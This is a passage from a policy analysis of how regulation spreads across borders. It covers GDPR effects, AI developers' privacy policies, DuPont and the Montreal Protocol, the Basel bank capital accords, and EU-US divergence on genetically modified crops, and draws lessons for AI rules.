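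The change didn't last on websites outside the law's scope. By mid-November 2018, they contacted far more third-party domains than they had just before the law took effect. Their cookie use had also returned to its earlier level by October. Cookie use then fell again in all four groups, perhaps because Apple's browser and Firefox had begun blocking many cookies. Websites the law covered kept their cookie use down.

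Legal uncertainty may explain the temporary drop. In 2018 foreign websites could not be sure how regulators would decide whether they were targeting Europeans, and they may have been cautious until the risk looked small. Peukert and colleagues had no comparison group beyond the GDPR's reach, so they can't rule out every other cause. The law's lasting effect outside its scope appears to have been weak, so the GDPR is a less impressive precedent than the number of similar privacy policies suggests.

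### What AI developers' privacy policies contain

In *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025) looked for European law in AI developers' policies. They collected 74 versions of privacy policies and 115 supplementary documents, up to August 2025, from 11 developers in the United States, France, China, Canada and Israel. For Google and Meta, they used only documents about AI services because the main policies cover the whole company.

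Developers often used the GDPR's vocabulary. Five of them, including France's Mistral and China's DeepSeek, named a "data controller", the GDPR's term for the organisation that decides how to use personal data. Several replaced "personal information" with the GDPR's phrase, "personal data". But only Mistral mentioned the AI Act, in a supplementary document.

The contrast is weaker evidence about the AI Act than it might seem. The GDPR requires companies to tell people how they use personal data, which they usually do in a privacy policy. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models mostly concern other matters, and they began to apply only in the last month of the study's data. Safety frameworks are a better place to look for the Act's influence, and both OpenAI and Google DeepMind added manipulation to the risks theirs cover after signing the Code of Practice.

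A developer's use of GDPR terms does not prove that it was following the EU directly. Tao and colleagues found that passages about user feedback in xAI's and Alibaba's policies closely resembled one in an earlier Anthropic policy. Companies that copy competitors' wording can adopt a European term with little thought to European law. Developers also confined some rights to Europe. OpenAI has a separate European privacy policy, and in February 2025 xAI moved its section on European rights into an addendum.

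Regulators seem to have had the most effect when they acted against a particular company. Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023, and a month later OpenAI updated its privacy policy to explain its legal grounds and how it trained its models. In August 2024 Ireland's regulator went to court over the use of Europeans' posts on X to train Grok, xAI's model, and nearly three months later xAI added a European section to its privacy policy. Tao and colleagues treat these as correlations, and found that developers also rewrote their policies when launching products. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which mostly gave instructions to federal agencies, had no visible effect on the policies.

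### What the GDPR cost

The largest estimate of harm concerns mobile apps. Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They estimated that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect.

The study mainly compares the periods before and after the law, because almost any app could have European users. Google's clean-ups of the store may therefore explain some of the exits. Many of the apps that disappeared also had few users. The fall in new apps is more worrying, because nobody can reliably predict which apps will succeed, and a market with half as many new apps will probably produce fewer successful ones.

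Jia, Jin and Wagman compared venture capital (investment in young companies) for technology firms in the EU and the United States. The first version of their study, from late 2018, estimated that the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% relative to the United States, and the amount raised in an average deal by 39.6%. The declines were largest among the youngest companies.

These figures cover only the first few months. Some investors may have delayed investing until they saw how regulators would interpret the law. If others moved their money from Europe to America, the comparison would also overstate the total loss, because it would count each moved deal twice, once as a European loss and once as an American gain.

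Two studies found that the market for web technology became more concentrated after the EU's privacy law took effect. Peukert and colleagues report that Johnson and colleagues (2020) estimated that websites' requests to outside companies fell by 15% and concentration rose by 17%. Peukert and colleagues themselves estimated that concentration rose by only 1.7%. Johnson and colleagues followed only the most popular websites in each country and had less data from before the law. They also found that most of the change had faded by the end of 2018, though it lasted among advertising companies.

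Peukert and colleagues measured market concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. The total rose by 16 points from about 951. Google's 29.7% share accounted for roughly 881 of the original points. Google then gained slightly on its competitors, and the rise in its share of about 0.27 percentage points is enough to explain the whole increase.

Other research has been more favorable to the law. Godinho de Matos and Adjerid (2021), whom Peukert and colleagues cite, found that more consumers agreed to let a company use their data after the GDPR, and that its sales rose because it could target its advertising better. None of the cost estimates here includes the value of privacy itself, so they can't show whether the law was worth having.

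### Which companies paid, and which might want such a rule

The law appears to have burdened small companies more than large ones. Among non-European websites with European visitors, those outside the world's 1,000 most popular cut their contacts with third parties by about 4.6%, while those in the top 1,000 cut theirs by about 1%. A large website can pay lawyers to find a legal way to keep its advertising tools, whereas a small one may find it cheaper to remove them. New apps and young companies looking for investment also did badly.

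The number of connections between websites and Google's services also fell, by about 2.6%, but Google's share rose because its competitors lost more. A dominant company could support a rule like this if it cared more about its position against rivals than about a small loss of revenue.

Facebook's behaviour at least partly fits that pattern. In March 2019 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for more countries to adopt rules like the GDPR. The law already bound Facebook in Europe, so the company had paid much of the cost of complying, and similar laws elsewhere would have bound its competitors too. But Zuckerberg was also trying to repair Facebook's reputation after the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal, and the company kept fighting European regulators over what the GDPR required.

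The largest AI developers may have the same reason to support strict rules, especially rules with a high fixed cost that apply to companies of every size. The EU's basic duties for general-purpose models apply to small providers too, so large developers could have this motive for supporting them. They have less of this motive to support California's SB 53, because its revenue threshold exempts start-ups from most of the duties. Anthropic's support for the bill is therefore somewhat better evidence that it accepted the rule on its merits, although the bill also cost the company little.

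### Companies that blocked Europeans

Some companies decided that European users weren't worth the cost. When the GDPR took effect, the Los Angeles Times and the Chicago Tribune blocked readers in the EU, and more than 1,000 American news sites were still unavailable there that August. Most were local newspapers, which earned little from Europeans, so their response fits Bradford's theory.

A company could also gain time by blocking European users temporarily. Instapaper, a service for saving articles to read later, shut out European users in May 2018 and readmitted them about two months later. Google and Meta later held back AI products from Europe over the same law, then released most of them there.

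### The EU's attempt to loosen its own law

The European Commission has proposed two sets of changes to the GDPR since 2025. Neither was in force in early December 2026.

The narrower proposal, from May 2025, would reduce record-keeping for medium-sized companies. The GDPR requires organisations to keep records of how they use personal data, with a limited exemption for small businesses. The proposal would extend this exemption to companies with fewer than 1,000 employees that stay below certain financial limits. Arthur Cox's *Proposed changes to the GDPR under Omnibus IV* explains that exempt companies would need records only for uses likely to pose a high risk to people. The European Parliament approved the proposal on 24 November 2026 by 572 votes to 44, according to Italpress' *Il Parlamento europeo dà il via libera a "Small mid cap"*. The Council of the EU, which represents the member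 states' governments, still had to adopt it formally.

This change would help some of the companies that the research suggests the GDPR hurt most. It would help the smallest start-ups less, since they already had a narrower exemption.

The broader proposal is the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission published in November 2025 alongside the AI Omnibus. Mondaq's *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR* describes it as part of a plan to cut companies' administrative burdens by at least 25%, and those of small and medium-sized businesses by 35%. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the Council's version would:

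- require companies to tell regulators about a data breach only if it was likely to pose a high risk to people, and give them 96 hours to do so instead of 72;
- let websites use cookies without consent for more purposes, such as counting visitors;
- clarify when companies can lawfully use personal data to develop AI;
- keep the definition of personal data but add an article on data in which a code replaces a person's name.

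The AI provision matters most to frontier developers. The privacy group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, argues that it would presume companies have a legitimate interest in using personal data for AI, so they would generally not need consent. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports that this could cover old chats and social media posts, as well as data about people who have never used the company's products. People could still object in specific cases. OpenAI, Google and Meta would benefit, but critics doubt that European companies have enough data or money to gain as much.

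noyb also disputes the claim that the definition of personal data would stay the same. It says that identifiers such as IP addresses and advertising codes would often fall outside the law. The Council's article follows a ruling by the EU's highest court that the same data can be personal for a company able to identify the people concerned and not for a company that can't. The practical effect would depend on how strictly regulators checked companies' claims that they couldn't identify anyone.

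Parliament had not adopted its position by late November, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), and it cannot start negotiations with the Council until it does. Its members had proposed more than 1,000 amendments by August. Barczentewicz, in *Brussels Tries to Fix the GDPR Without Making It Worse*, expected the process to continue into 2027, although EU leaders had asked for an agreement by the end of 2026.

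If the changes pass, some may affect users outside Europe even if no other government acts. A company that uses one privacy policy everywhere could loosen it for Americans and Europeans at the same time. Countries that modelled their laws on the GDPR would keep the stricter rules until their own legislatures changed them, so the EU might no longer be the strictest market for a company operating in several of those countries.

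## Ozone-depleting chemicals and bank capital: firms that wanted rivals bound too

In the 1970s and 1980s, American chemical companies and banks argued that strict national rules would hand business to foreign rivals. AI developers who ask for a level playing field make much the same argument. Governments eventually agreed on international standards for both industries, so we can see what firms did once the rules bound their competitors too.

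### The price of acting alone on CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers once used to cool refrigerators, propel sprays, blow foam and clean electronics. The American company DuPont had more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation.

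DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat, and asked for two or three years to find out. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) recounts that consumers moved faster. In 1975 the household products maker Johnson Wax announced it would remove CFCs from its sprays. Other brands followed, putting as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most aerosols, while European producers such as Britain's ICI kept selling them for that use.

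Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that American producers lost 20% of the world market because the United States acted alone. CFCs were expensive to transport relative to their price, so companies made them near their customers. The American share would therefore have fallen simply because Americans bought fewer sprays containing CFCs, a decline that began before the ban. Losing customers to countries with laxer rules probably wasn't the main cause. Even so, DuPont had lost a business that its European competitors kept, and spare capacity held down its prices for more than a decade.

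In 1980 the EPA proposed limits on other uses of CFCs. DuPont helped organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a group of producers and users, to resist them. The threat of regulation soon faded, as the National Academy of Sciences cut its forecast of ozone loss from 16% to between 2% and 4% and the Reagan administration disliked new regulation. DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes, which were either too toxic or too expensive to compete with CFCs.

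### Why DuPont changed sides

In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The models had predicted only a slow decline, and nobody yet knew whether CFCs were responsible. The next year two DuPont scientists calculated that continued growth in CFC production would significantly deplete the ozone layer under almost every assumption they tried. They recommended capping production at its existing level. Senior managers agreed, and in September 1986 DuPont announced its support for international limits, just after the Alliance did.

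DuPont said it had followed the science. That is partly convincing, since its own calculations were new, but the strongest evidence linking chlorine to the ozone hole came in 1987, after the company had changed its position. *Du Pont*, a hostile case study, points out that in 1986 the Alliance was still calling the science too uncertain to justify any action. New findings seem to explain DuPont's next step better. In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. Maxwell and Briscoe think the 1986 decision had already made that outcome clear.

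Fear of American law better explains why DuPont wanted an international rule. EPA officials were saying that only an immediate 85% cut in production would stop chlorine from accumulating. The Alliance's director and one of the two DuPont scientists believed that strict domestic limits were inevitable unless the industry acted. The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, was milder and required a 50% cut by 2000. DuPont also made its support conditional on American officials ensuring that the treaty gave European producers no advantage.

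DuPont also stood to profit from substitutes. By the 1980s it was earning little from the main CFCs. It expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few companies had the skill to make them. Customers would not pay such prices while CFCs were available, so only governments could create the market. DuPont later planned to meet up to 40% of future CFC demand with one family of substitutes, HCFCs. At five times the CFC price, 40% of the old volume would double revenue, though the substitutes also cost more to make. *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, quotes a DuPont manager, Michael Parr, as saying that in this industry "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle".

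DuPont had identified several substitutes by the late 1970s and still opposed further limits, so substitutes can't explain when it changed its position. In the mid-1980s, scientists discovered the ozone hole, and political pressure followed. DuPont probably expected American law to take away much of its CFC business anyway, and saw that a worldwide rule would cost it less than an American one and might even make it money. In terms of the acceptance rule given earlier, the substitutes raised the benefit of a standard, and the treaty raised the share of rivals that the standard bound.

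The profits were less certain than DuPont had hoped. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning, or stopped cleaning circuit boards, instead of waiting for DuPont's new product. DuPont had also invited regulation without being able to control how far it went. Congress taxed the windfall profits from CFCs and scheduled an eventual ban on the most widely used HCFC.

### The treaty's trade limits

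The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs between members and non-members so that a country couldn't stay out, attract CFC producers and export to everyone else. This removed the competitive advantage of staying out, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*. The penalty for staying out grew as more countries joined. A non-member that exported half its CFCs would lose 5% of its sales if a tenth of those exports went to members, and 45% if nine-tenths did.

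A trade penalty works only if outsiders believe that members will impose it. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a treaty has to enforce both participation and compliance, but warns that trade restrictions strong enough to do this may lack credibility and legitimacy. CFCs were an easier case than greenhouse gases because members could refuse one class of chemicals at little cost, and those with their own producers gained from keeping out cheap imports. A climate treaty that restricted trade in everything made with fossil fuels would hurt the countries imposing it. Barrett therefore recommends separate, linked agreements on individual gases. In 2024 he and his co-authors again called for narrow, binding agreements modelled on the Montreal Protocol, according to Project Syndicate's *Scott Barrett*.

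A threat was not enough to persuade poorer countries. They used less than a fifth of the world's CFCs, but their use was growing quickly, and they objected to paying for damage that richer countries had done. In 1990 the richer countries agreed to create a fund to help poorer ones switch from CFCs, and governments strengthened the treaty to require an end to CFC production by 2000. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, later counted 163 ratifications.

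### Why American banks complained about Japanese ones

A bank's capital is roughly what its shareholders have put in plus the profits it has kept. The bank borrows the rest of what it lends, mostly from depositors. A bank with $100 in loans and $5 in capital can lose $5 before it owes more than it has. With $2.50 in capital, it can lose only half as much.

Holding less capital also lets a bank charge less. In an example from Kapstein (1989), *Resolving the regulator's dilemma*, shareholders demand a 50% return, so a bank with $5 in capital must earn $2.50 for them, while a bank with $2.50 in capital must earn only $1.25. The weaker bank can therefore offer customers a cheaper loan, but if it fails, the government may have to repay its depositors.

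In 1982 Mexico announced that it could not make its interest payments. The nine largest American banks had lent the equivalent of 140% of their capital to Mexico, Argentina and Brazil, according to Oatley's *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation*. The International Monetary Fund needed more money to lend to such countries, partly so that they could keep paying the banks. Congress agreed to provide $8.4 billion but in return demanded that American banks hold more capital.

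The banks replied that lower capital requirements abroad already gave an advantage to foreign competitors, particularly the Japanese, who owned seven of the world's ten largest banks. Congress then tied the higher American requirements to an international agreement.

Central banks were already discussing an international agreement on bank capital at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, Switzerland, with little success. In 1984 a working group found a way to compare capital levels across countries. The comparison showed that Swiss banks held capital worth about 7% of their assets and French banks less than 2%, which made a compromise look even harder. The same year Continental Illinois, one of the largest American banks, collapsed. Congress wanted stricter rules, but the American Bankers Association said it would oppose any increase that the United States made alone. *Regulatory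 Competition and International Cooperation* (Genschel and Plümper, 1997) describes how the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, resolved this conflict.

In July 1986 the Federal Reserve approached the Bank of England, whose rules were similar to its own. They negotiated in secret and published a joint proposal on 8 January 1987. The Bank of England's *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987) presented the proposal as a response to growing demands from international banks for convergence.

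Other central banks were angry but could not ignore the proposal, because the United States and Britain might make access to New York and London conditional on the new standard, and no international bank could give up both markets. Japan, already in a trade dispute with the United States, accepted the proposal with some revisions. Germany and Switzerland then gave in too, and the central banks approved the Basel Accord in July 1988.

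The accord required internationally active banks to hold capital equal to 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. A $100 loan to a company counted in full and required $8 of capital. A $100 mortgage counted at half its value and required $4, while a loan to a rich country's government required none.

More than 100 countries had adopted the standard by the late 1990s, although Quillin notes that no mechanism enforced it. Credit rating agencies had begun to use it to judge banks, so a bank with too little capital had to pay more to borrow from other banks. Governments outside the original group adopted the rules to help their banks prove they were sound.

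### Shared risk or shifted costs

Kapstein presents the accord as a solution to a problem governments had in common. Each was tempted to relax its rules to give its banks a cost advantage, and together they were making the financial system more fragile. He argues that market changes, a better shared understanding of the risks, and American and British leadership made an agreement possible.

Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, explain the international standard for bank capital mainly through American domestic politics. Congress wanted safer banks, and the banks did not want to lose business to Japan. The standard let American politicians satisfy both by moving part of the cost to foreign banks. They argue that other governments agreed only after the United States used its market power to make the existing arrangement impossible to keep.

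The order of events supports Oatley and Nabors's explanation. Governments knew about the risk in early 1986, when the talks were close to failing. By late 1987 they had a draft agreement, and the main change in between was the implied threat to market access. Kapstein's explanation fits the standard's later spread better, since countries such as Australia and Norway adopted it without an organised campaign to make them.

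A tax plan that failed at about the same time shows the limits of this approach. In 1989 the European Commission proposed a common 15% tax on interest from savings and bonds. Britain and Luxembourg objected, and Germany dropped its own new tax within months, after investors moved money abroad. When Germany tried again in 1993, it collected 11 billion marks instead of the 24 billion it had expected.

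Genschel and Plümper explain the difference by how easily each business could move. Savers could put money in Luxembourg or Switzerland at little cost, whereas large-scale lending depended on the staff and markets of a few financial centres. Three governments were therefore enough to make the capital standard worthwhile, but a savings tax needed almost every government to take part. Banks elsewhere found it more awkward not to meet the capital standard as more countries adopted it, while each country that adopted the tax would have sent more money to the remaining havens.

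### How far countries have departed from later Basel standards

The 1988 standard was easy to game. A loan to an indebted start-up needed as much capital as one to a top-rated company and earned more interest, so banks had a reason to prefer the start-up. They could also bundle their safest loans into securities and move them off their books. Oatley reports a Federal Reserve estimate that these securities equalled more than 25% of the total assets of the ten largest American banks. Regulators wanted better risk categories, but any change started a new argument over whose banks would gain.

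Governments agreed on much stricter standards, known as Basel III, after the 2008 financial crisis. Later additions included new rules on trading losses. The final package, agreed in 2017, added an "output floor", which limits how far a bank can lower its capital requirement by using its own risk models.

The United States still had not put the trading rules or the final package into force by early December 2026. Regulators under President Biden proposed a version that would have raised capital requirements by 19%, but they never finalised it. Critics said an increase that large could weaken American banks against international rivals, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Regulators Unveil Plans to Ease Big Bank Capital Rules*. A common standard had not ended that complaint, partly because each country writes its own version.

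In March 2026 the regulators instead proposed a cut that, together with changes to the annual tests of how banks would survive a recession, would lower the largest banks' capital requirements by 4.8%. Federal Reserve staff called the plan broadly consistent with Basel and expected it to raise the chance of bank failures by an "immaterial amount", according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Open Board Meeting* (2026). But Wilkes (2026) reports in *Europe's next chore* that the plan rejects the output floor, which leaves the EU with difficult decisions about its own. On 1 December the Federal Reserve was preparing the final rules, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

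The EU has applied Basel III since January 2025, except for the trading rules, which it put off for two years. In June 2026 the European Commission adopted a further three years of relief, to the end of 2029, while it watches what the United States and Britain do. The measures include a multiplier to offset the extra capital some banks would need (Avcioglu, 2026, *EU delays new market risk capital rules for banks by 3 years*). The commissioner responsible, Maria Luís Albuquerque, said this would "preserve a level playing field". The Commission also plans permanent changes to the trading rules.

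Other governments tightened their rules in 1987 because the United States insisted, but the EU is now loosening its rules because the United States might loosen its own. The standard has weakened but not collapsed, and the Federal Reserve (2026) expects American banks to keep far more capital than they had before the 2008 crisis.

### Which of these conditions AI meets

| What helped the agreement | CFCs | Bank capital |
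|---|---|---|
| Few firms | Fewer than half a dozen major producers | Large banks that depended on New York, London and Tokyo |
| A measurable quantity | Production, which the industry already reported | Capital as a share of risk-weighted assets |
| A penalty for staying out | Loss of trade with members | Possible loss of access to New York and London; later, costlier borrowing |
| A credible threat of national rules | The EPA's push for deep cuts | Pressure from Congress, then a joint US-UK standard |

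Only a handful of companies train frontier AI models, nearly all of them in the United States or China, so two governments could bind most of them. But on bank capital, the Federal Reserve began with the Bank of England because their rules were alike, and then pressed Japan, whose banks needed the American market. The United States and China regulate AI very differently, and Chinese developers depend much less on American customers than Japanese banks did.

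Regulators can measure the computing power used to train a model, but a limit based on it can miss capable models, as Anthropic's figures showed. Computing power is therefore a rougher measure of harm than tonnes of a given CFC, which do the same damage whoever releases them. As with the Basel risk weights, a rough measure gives companies a reason to look for whatever is most profitable and least safe within each category.

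The EU and China can each exclude a model that breaks their own rules, but no treaty commits countries to exclude models from places without safety standards. Such a ban would be hard to enforce against open-weight models. Advanced chips are easier to control because they are physical goods from a few suppliers. Countries could agree to sell them only to those that enforce a common safety standard. If China joined, the United States would have to sell it chips and give up some of the lead that US export controls are meant to protect.

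The threat of national rules is stronger than it was a year ago, but still weak. In 1986 DuPont expected strict American limits whatever it did. Today, California's latest proposals and the federal bills are not law, and the White House prefers voluntary commitments. Congress could borrow from the banking case and pass a strict rule that took effect once other countries matched it. That would remove most of the objection from companies that oppose a rule only because their rivals would not be bound by it. But one foreign government could keep the American rule from ever taking effect by refusing to match it.

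AI developers also have no new product that, like DuPont's substitutes, would sell for far more once the law banned the old one. A company with unusually good safety methods might gain if everyone had to meet its standard, but it would still be selling much the same product.

Genschel and Plümper's comparison suggests that some AI rules would spread more easily than others. If business customers and insurers began to demand safety test results, as rating agencies did with bank capital, developers would have a reason to test even where no law required it. A limit on the speed of development would work more like the savings tax, because a company that refused it could gain more as more of its rivals accepted it.

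## Genetically modified crops: rules that stayed apart

Governments never reached the kind of agreement on genetically modified (GM) crops that they reached on CFCs and bank capital. A GM crop is one whose genes scientists have altered in a laboratory, often by adding a gene from another species. The EU has regulated such crops much more strictly than the United States since about 1990. The EU was also a large, rich market that American farmers wanted to sell to. Vogel's theory of the California effect suggests that American practice should therefore have moved towards European rules, but it mostly didn't.

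The main account of the dispute is *When Cooperation Fails* (2009), by the political scientist Mark Pollack and the law professor Gregory Shaffer. They summarised its argument in *The Interaction of International and Domestic Law* (2010), on the law blog Opinio Juris.

### Regulating the product or the process

Lynch and Vogel (2001), in *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States*, describe how the split began. In the 1980s, the EPA wanted new procedures for assessing the risks of GM organisms, while the White House science office, the Department of Agriculture and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted to regulate only the finished products. A White House working group, which met in private, sided with those three and decided that existing laws were enough.

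On this view, a tomato's safety depends on what it contains, not on how the breeder made it. In 1994 the FDA found that the Flavr Savr, a GM tomato designed to last longer, was as safe as an ordinary one. After that, new GM foods did not need a full scientific review or a label just because they were genetically modified.

The European Commission had a similar internal dispute, but its environment department won. It drafted a law covering any organism made by genetic modification, over the research department's objections. Under Directive 90/220, adopted in 1990, a company needed an environmental risk assessment before testing a GM crop outdoors and a further approval to sell it. Member states could object to the sale and temporarily ban an approved product if they had reason to think it dangerous.

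Until the mid-1980s, American rules on health and environmental risks were generally stricter than European ones, and as late as June 1997 France voted to allow farmers to grow a GM maize. This history makes the difference between the two systems hard to explain by culture. Pollack and Shaffer give more weight to campaign groups and bad luck. The first American GM soybeans and maize reached Europe without labels in late 1996, when food scandals such as mad cow disease had already damaged trust in regulators, and campaigners took advantage of the timing. In their view, the two systems need not have diverged so far, but they then became very hard to change.

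### The halt on approvals and the labelling rules

The EU stopped approving new GM crops in October 1998 and resumed in 2004. No law ordered the halt, and the EU later denied that the halt had happened. Lynch and Vogel counted 50 GM crops that the US Department of Agriculture had approved and nine that the EU had licensed.

In April 2004 the EU began to require labels on all GM food, according to *Building a Transatlantic Biotech Partnership* in Issues in Science and Technology. Food is exempt only if its GM content is accidental and no more than 0.9%. AICGS, a research institute on Germany, explained in 2013 that food made from a GM crop needs the label even if no trace of the modification remains. An inspector often can't tell from refined oil whether the soybeans were modified, so companies have to keep records of where their ingredients came from, a requirement known as traceability.

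Few European shoppers ever saw a GM label, because supermarkets and food manufacturers had already begun removing GM ingredients to avoid labelling them.

### The 2006 ruling

The United States, Canada and Argentina complained about the EU to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2003. A WTO panel ruled in September 2006 that the EU had operated a general halt on approvals from June 1999 to August 2003, causing "undue delays". The panel also found undue delays for 24 of the 27 products in the case, and found that several member states had banned approved products without a proper risk assessment (WTO, 2006).

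The panel rejected most of the other claims. Pollack and Shaffer call its approach procedural, because the panel told governments how to reach decisions on GM products but not how strict those decisions could be. The EU could keep its approval system as long as it made decisions without undue delay.

Approvals resumed after the case. The WTO (2010) reported that the EU had authorised 34 GM products between the start of the case and December 2010, though the United States complained that the EU had approved none since August. Lieberman and Zito, in *Contested frames*, found that GM foods were still not readily available in EU countries four years after the ruling. The WTO's power to press the Commission for decisions did not extend to making supermarkets stock the products.

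In January 2008 the United States asked for permission to retaliate against European exports. The two sides suspended that request a month later, and the US trade representative's office (USTR) still lists the case as pending on its page *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*. American diplomats raise it every month. In USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), they again asked the EU to deal with "undue delays" and noted that it had authorised only two products so far that year.

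The EU's diplomats replied in July that the ruling does not cover the EU's approval system (EEAS, *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026*, 2026). The same document shows that, under the current system, member states vote on a GM soybean or maize without reaching a sufficient majority for or against it, which leaves the Commission to authorise it.

Still, the ruling and the talks around it may have helped. *Who Decides and Why?* (Opinio Juris, 2010), a response to the book, credits international institutions with containing the dispute and preventing a trade war.

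### Why the European market did not change American farming

American farmers adopted GM crops before Europe tightened its rules. GM soybeans made up about 2% of the American harvest in 1996. They covered 17% of the soybean area in 1997 and around 68% in 2001, according to Agricultural Policy Review's *How Will China's Genetically Modified Soybean Adoption Impact the Soybean Market?*. When the EU's labelling rules took effect in 2004, American growers would have had to reverse a change they had already made on most of their soybean land.

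They could also manage without some of their European customers. The American share of Europe's maize imports fell from 86% in 1995 to 12% in 1999, which cost American exporters an estimated $200 million a year. But Europe grew nearly all the maize it needed, so it had never been a large market. American soybean exports to Europe fell by more, from $2.6 billion to $1 billion. The US Department of Agriculture blamed most of the fall between 1997 and 1998 on cheaper soybeans from Argentina, many of which were also GM.

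*Genes, Trade, and Regulation* (Bernauer, 2003) estimated total American losses at several hundred million dollars a year, when the world market for GM crops and foods was worth about $17 billion. Higher farm subsidies also eased the tension between American farmers and the companies that sold them GM seed.

Buyers who wanted non-GM crops could order them separately. In 1996 Unilever's German division cancelled an order for 650,000 tonnes of soybeans unless the seller could guarantee that none were GM. Separation was harder for processed food, which mixes ingredients from many farms, and AICGS says the 0.9% limit made it prohibitively difficult for American producers to export such food to the EU. In either case, a company could supply Europe separately or stop selling there, without changing what it did at home. Bradford's condition that products be costly to split by market was therefore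 not met.

Seed companies also had no equivalent of the catalytic converter, which let a carmaker sell the same cleaner car everywhere. No improvement to a GM soybean would satisfy shoppers who wanted no GM food at all, so only the older product suited them.

This may explain why European biotechnology companies fought the rules too. Novartis, AgrEvo and Zeneca faced the same restrictions in Europe as their American rival Monsanto, but they still lobbied for the lightest possible rules and opposed compulsory labels. Under the acceptance rule used earlier, the standard cost them more than it benefited them, even though it bound every competitor. Retailers found the rules much easier to accept because they could sell other food.

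European opinion did not soften either. In the late 1990s, 69% of consumers in Austria, 50% in Germany and 39% in Britain considered genetic modification in food a serious risk, compared with 14% of Americans. When Monsanto ran an advertising campaign in Britain in 1998, the share of consumers with a negative opinion rose from 44% to 51%. Shoppers also had little to gain. Bernauer cites an estimate that the price of soybeans would fall by only 1.7% if farmers everywhere adopted GM varieties.

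American acceptance was weaker than the polls suggest. In August 1999 only a third of Americans knew that supermarkets sold GM food, and in another poll that year 81% wanted compulsory labels. Bernauer thinks political structure helped keep that demand from changing the rules. In the EU, countries that favoured GM crops repeatedly gave way to stricter ones to keep trade flowing within the single market, and a minority of governments could block any loosening of the rules. In the United States three federal agencies made the decisions, and states had little room to set stricter rules.

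Some scholars expected the United States to tighten its rules anyway. In 2000 companies recalled food containing StarLink, a GM maize that regulators had approved only for animals. Prakash and Kollman argued in *Biopolitics in the EU and the U.S.* that the episode had made it possible for American standards to rise towards European ones.

They were right only to a small extent. Vermont passed a labelling law, but Congress overrode it with a national one in 2016. The federal law lets companies provide the information through a code that shoppers scan with a phone, and the rules under it allow up to 5% accidental GM content in an ingredient, more than five times the EU's limit.

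### Where European rules did have influence

The EU had the most influence over GM crops that nobody had planted yet. According to Pollack and Shaffer, American farmers were reluctant to adopt new GM varieties that Europe and other large export markets might reject, even where American law allowed them. Bernauer concludes that the split between American and European rules did much to delay GM wheat and rice. American regulators also began to require more trials before companies could sell many GM seeds, although the government maintained that GM crops were no different from others.

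Many poorer countries refused foreign help with GM crops for fear of losing export customers in Europe and other markets where these crops were unpopular. Norway, Switzerland and much of central and eastern Europe, which traded heavily with the EU, followed its approach, while Canada kept to the American approach. Australia, Japan, South Korea and Russia required labels but were on average less strict than the EU.

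This influence did not stop the main GM crops. About 75% of the soybeans planted worldwide are now GM, according to an official figure in National Law Review's *APEC Holds High-Level Policy Dialogue on Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026).

ThePrint reported that China studied GM food crops for decades without letting farmers plant them, because of opposition to the technology. It did allow GM cotton, and imports of GM soybeans and maize for animal feed. It then began large trials of GM maize, and in 2024 it approved 12 more GM crop varieties.

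Chinese farmers planted 3.3 million hectares of GM maize in 2025, four times as much as the year before, according to CME Group's *How China’s Food Security Goals Could Reshape Global Markets*. That is around 8% of the country's maize area, if the total was close to the 43 million hectares ThePrint gave for an earlier year. The government issued 42 more licences to seed companies in November 2025, according to USDA's *China Issues Third Round of Genetically Engineered Corn Seed Production* (2025).

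China imports maize to feed its animals, so fear of losing European customers is unlikely to explain its caution about genetically modified crops. Its government became less cautious mainly to make the country less dependent on imported food.

### The EU's new law on gene-edited plants

The EU may now narrow the gap. Gene editing lets breeders change a plant's own genes at a chosen point, without adding any from an unrelated species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the GM rules covered gene-edited plants. On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament voted 431 to 201, with 29 abstentions, to exempt many of them, according to Food Ingredients First's *NGT update* (2026). Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) calls this the most radical change to the EU's GM rules in three decades.

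Regulation (EU) 2026/1388 creates two categories. The law treats plants with simpler changes, like those that ordinary breeding can produce, as conventional crops once a check confirms that they qualify. According to the European Commission, plants with more complex changes still need a risk assessment, authorisation and a GM label. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) describes the change as a move to judging gene-edited plants by their final genetic make-up instead of how breeders made them. This is close to the principle the United States adopted in the 1980s.

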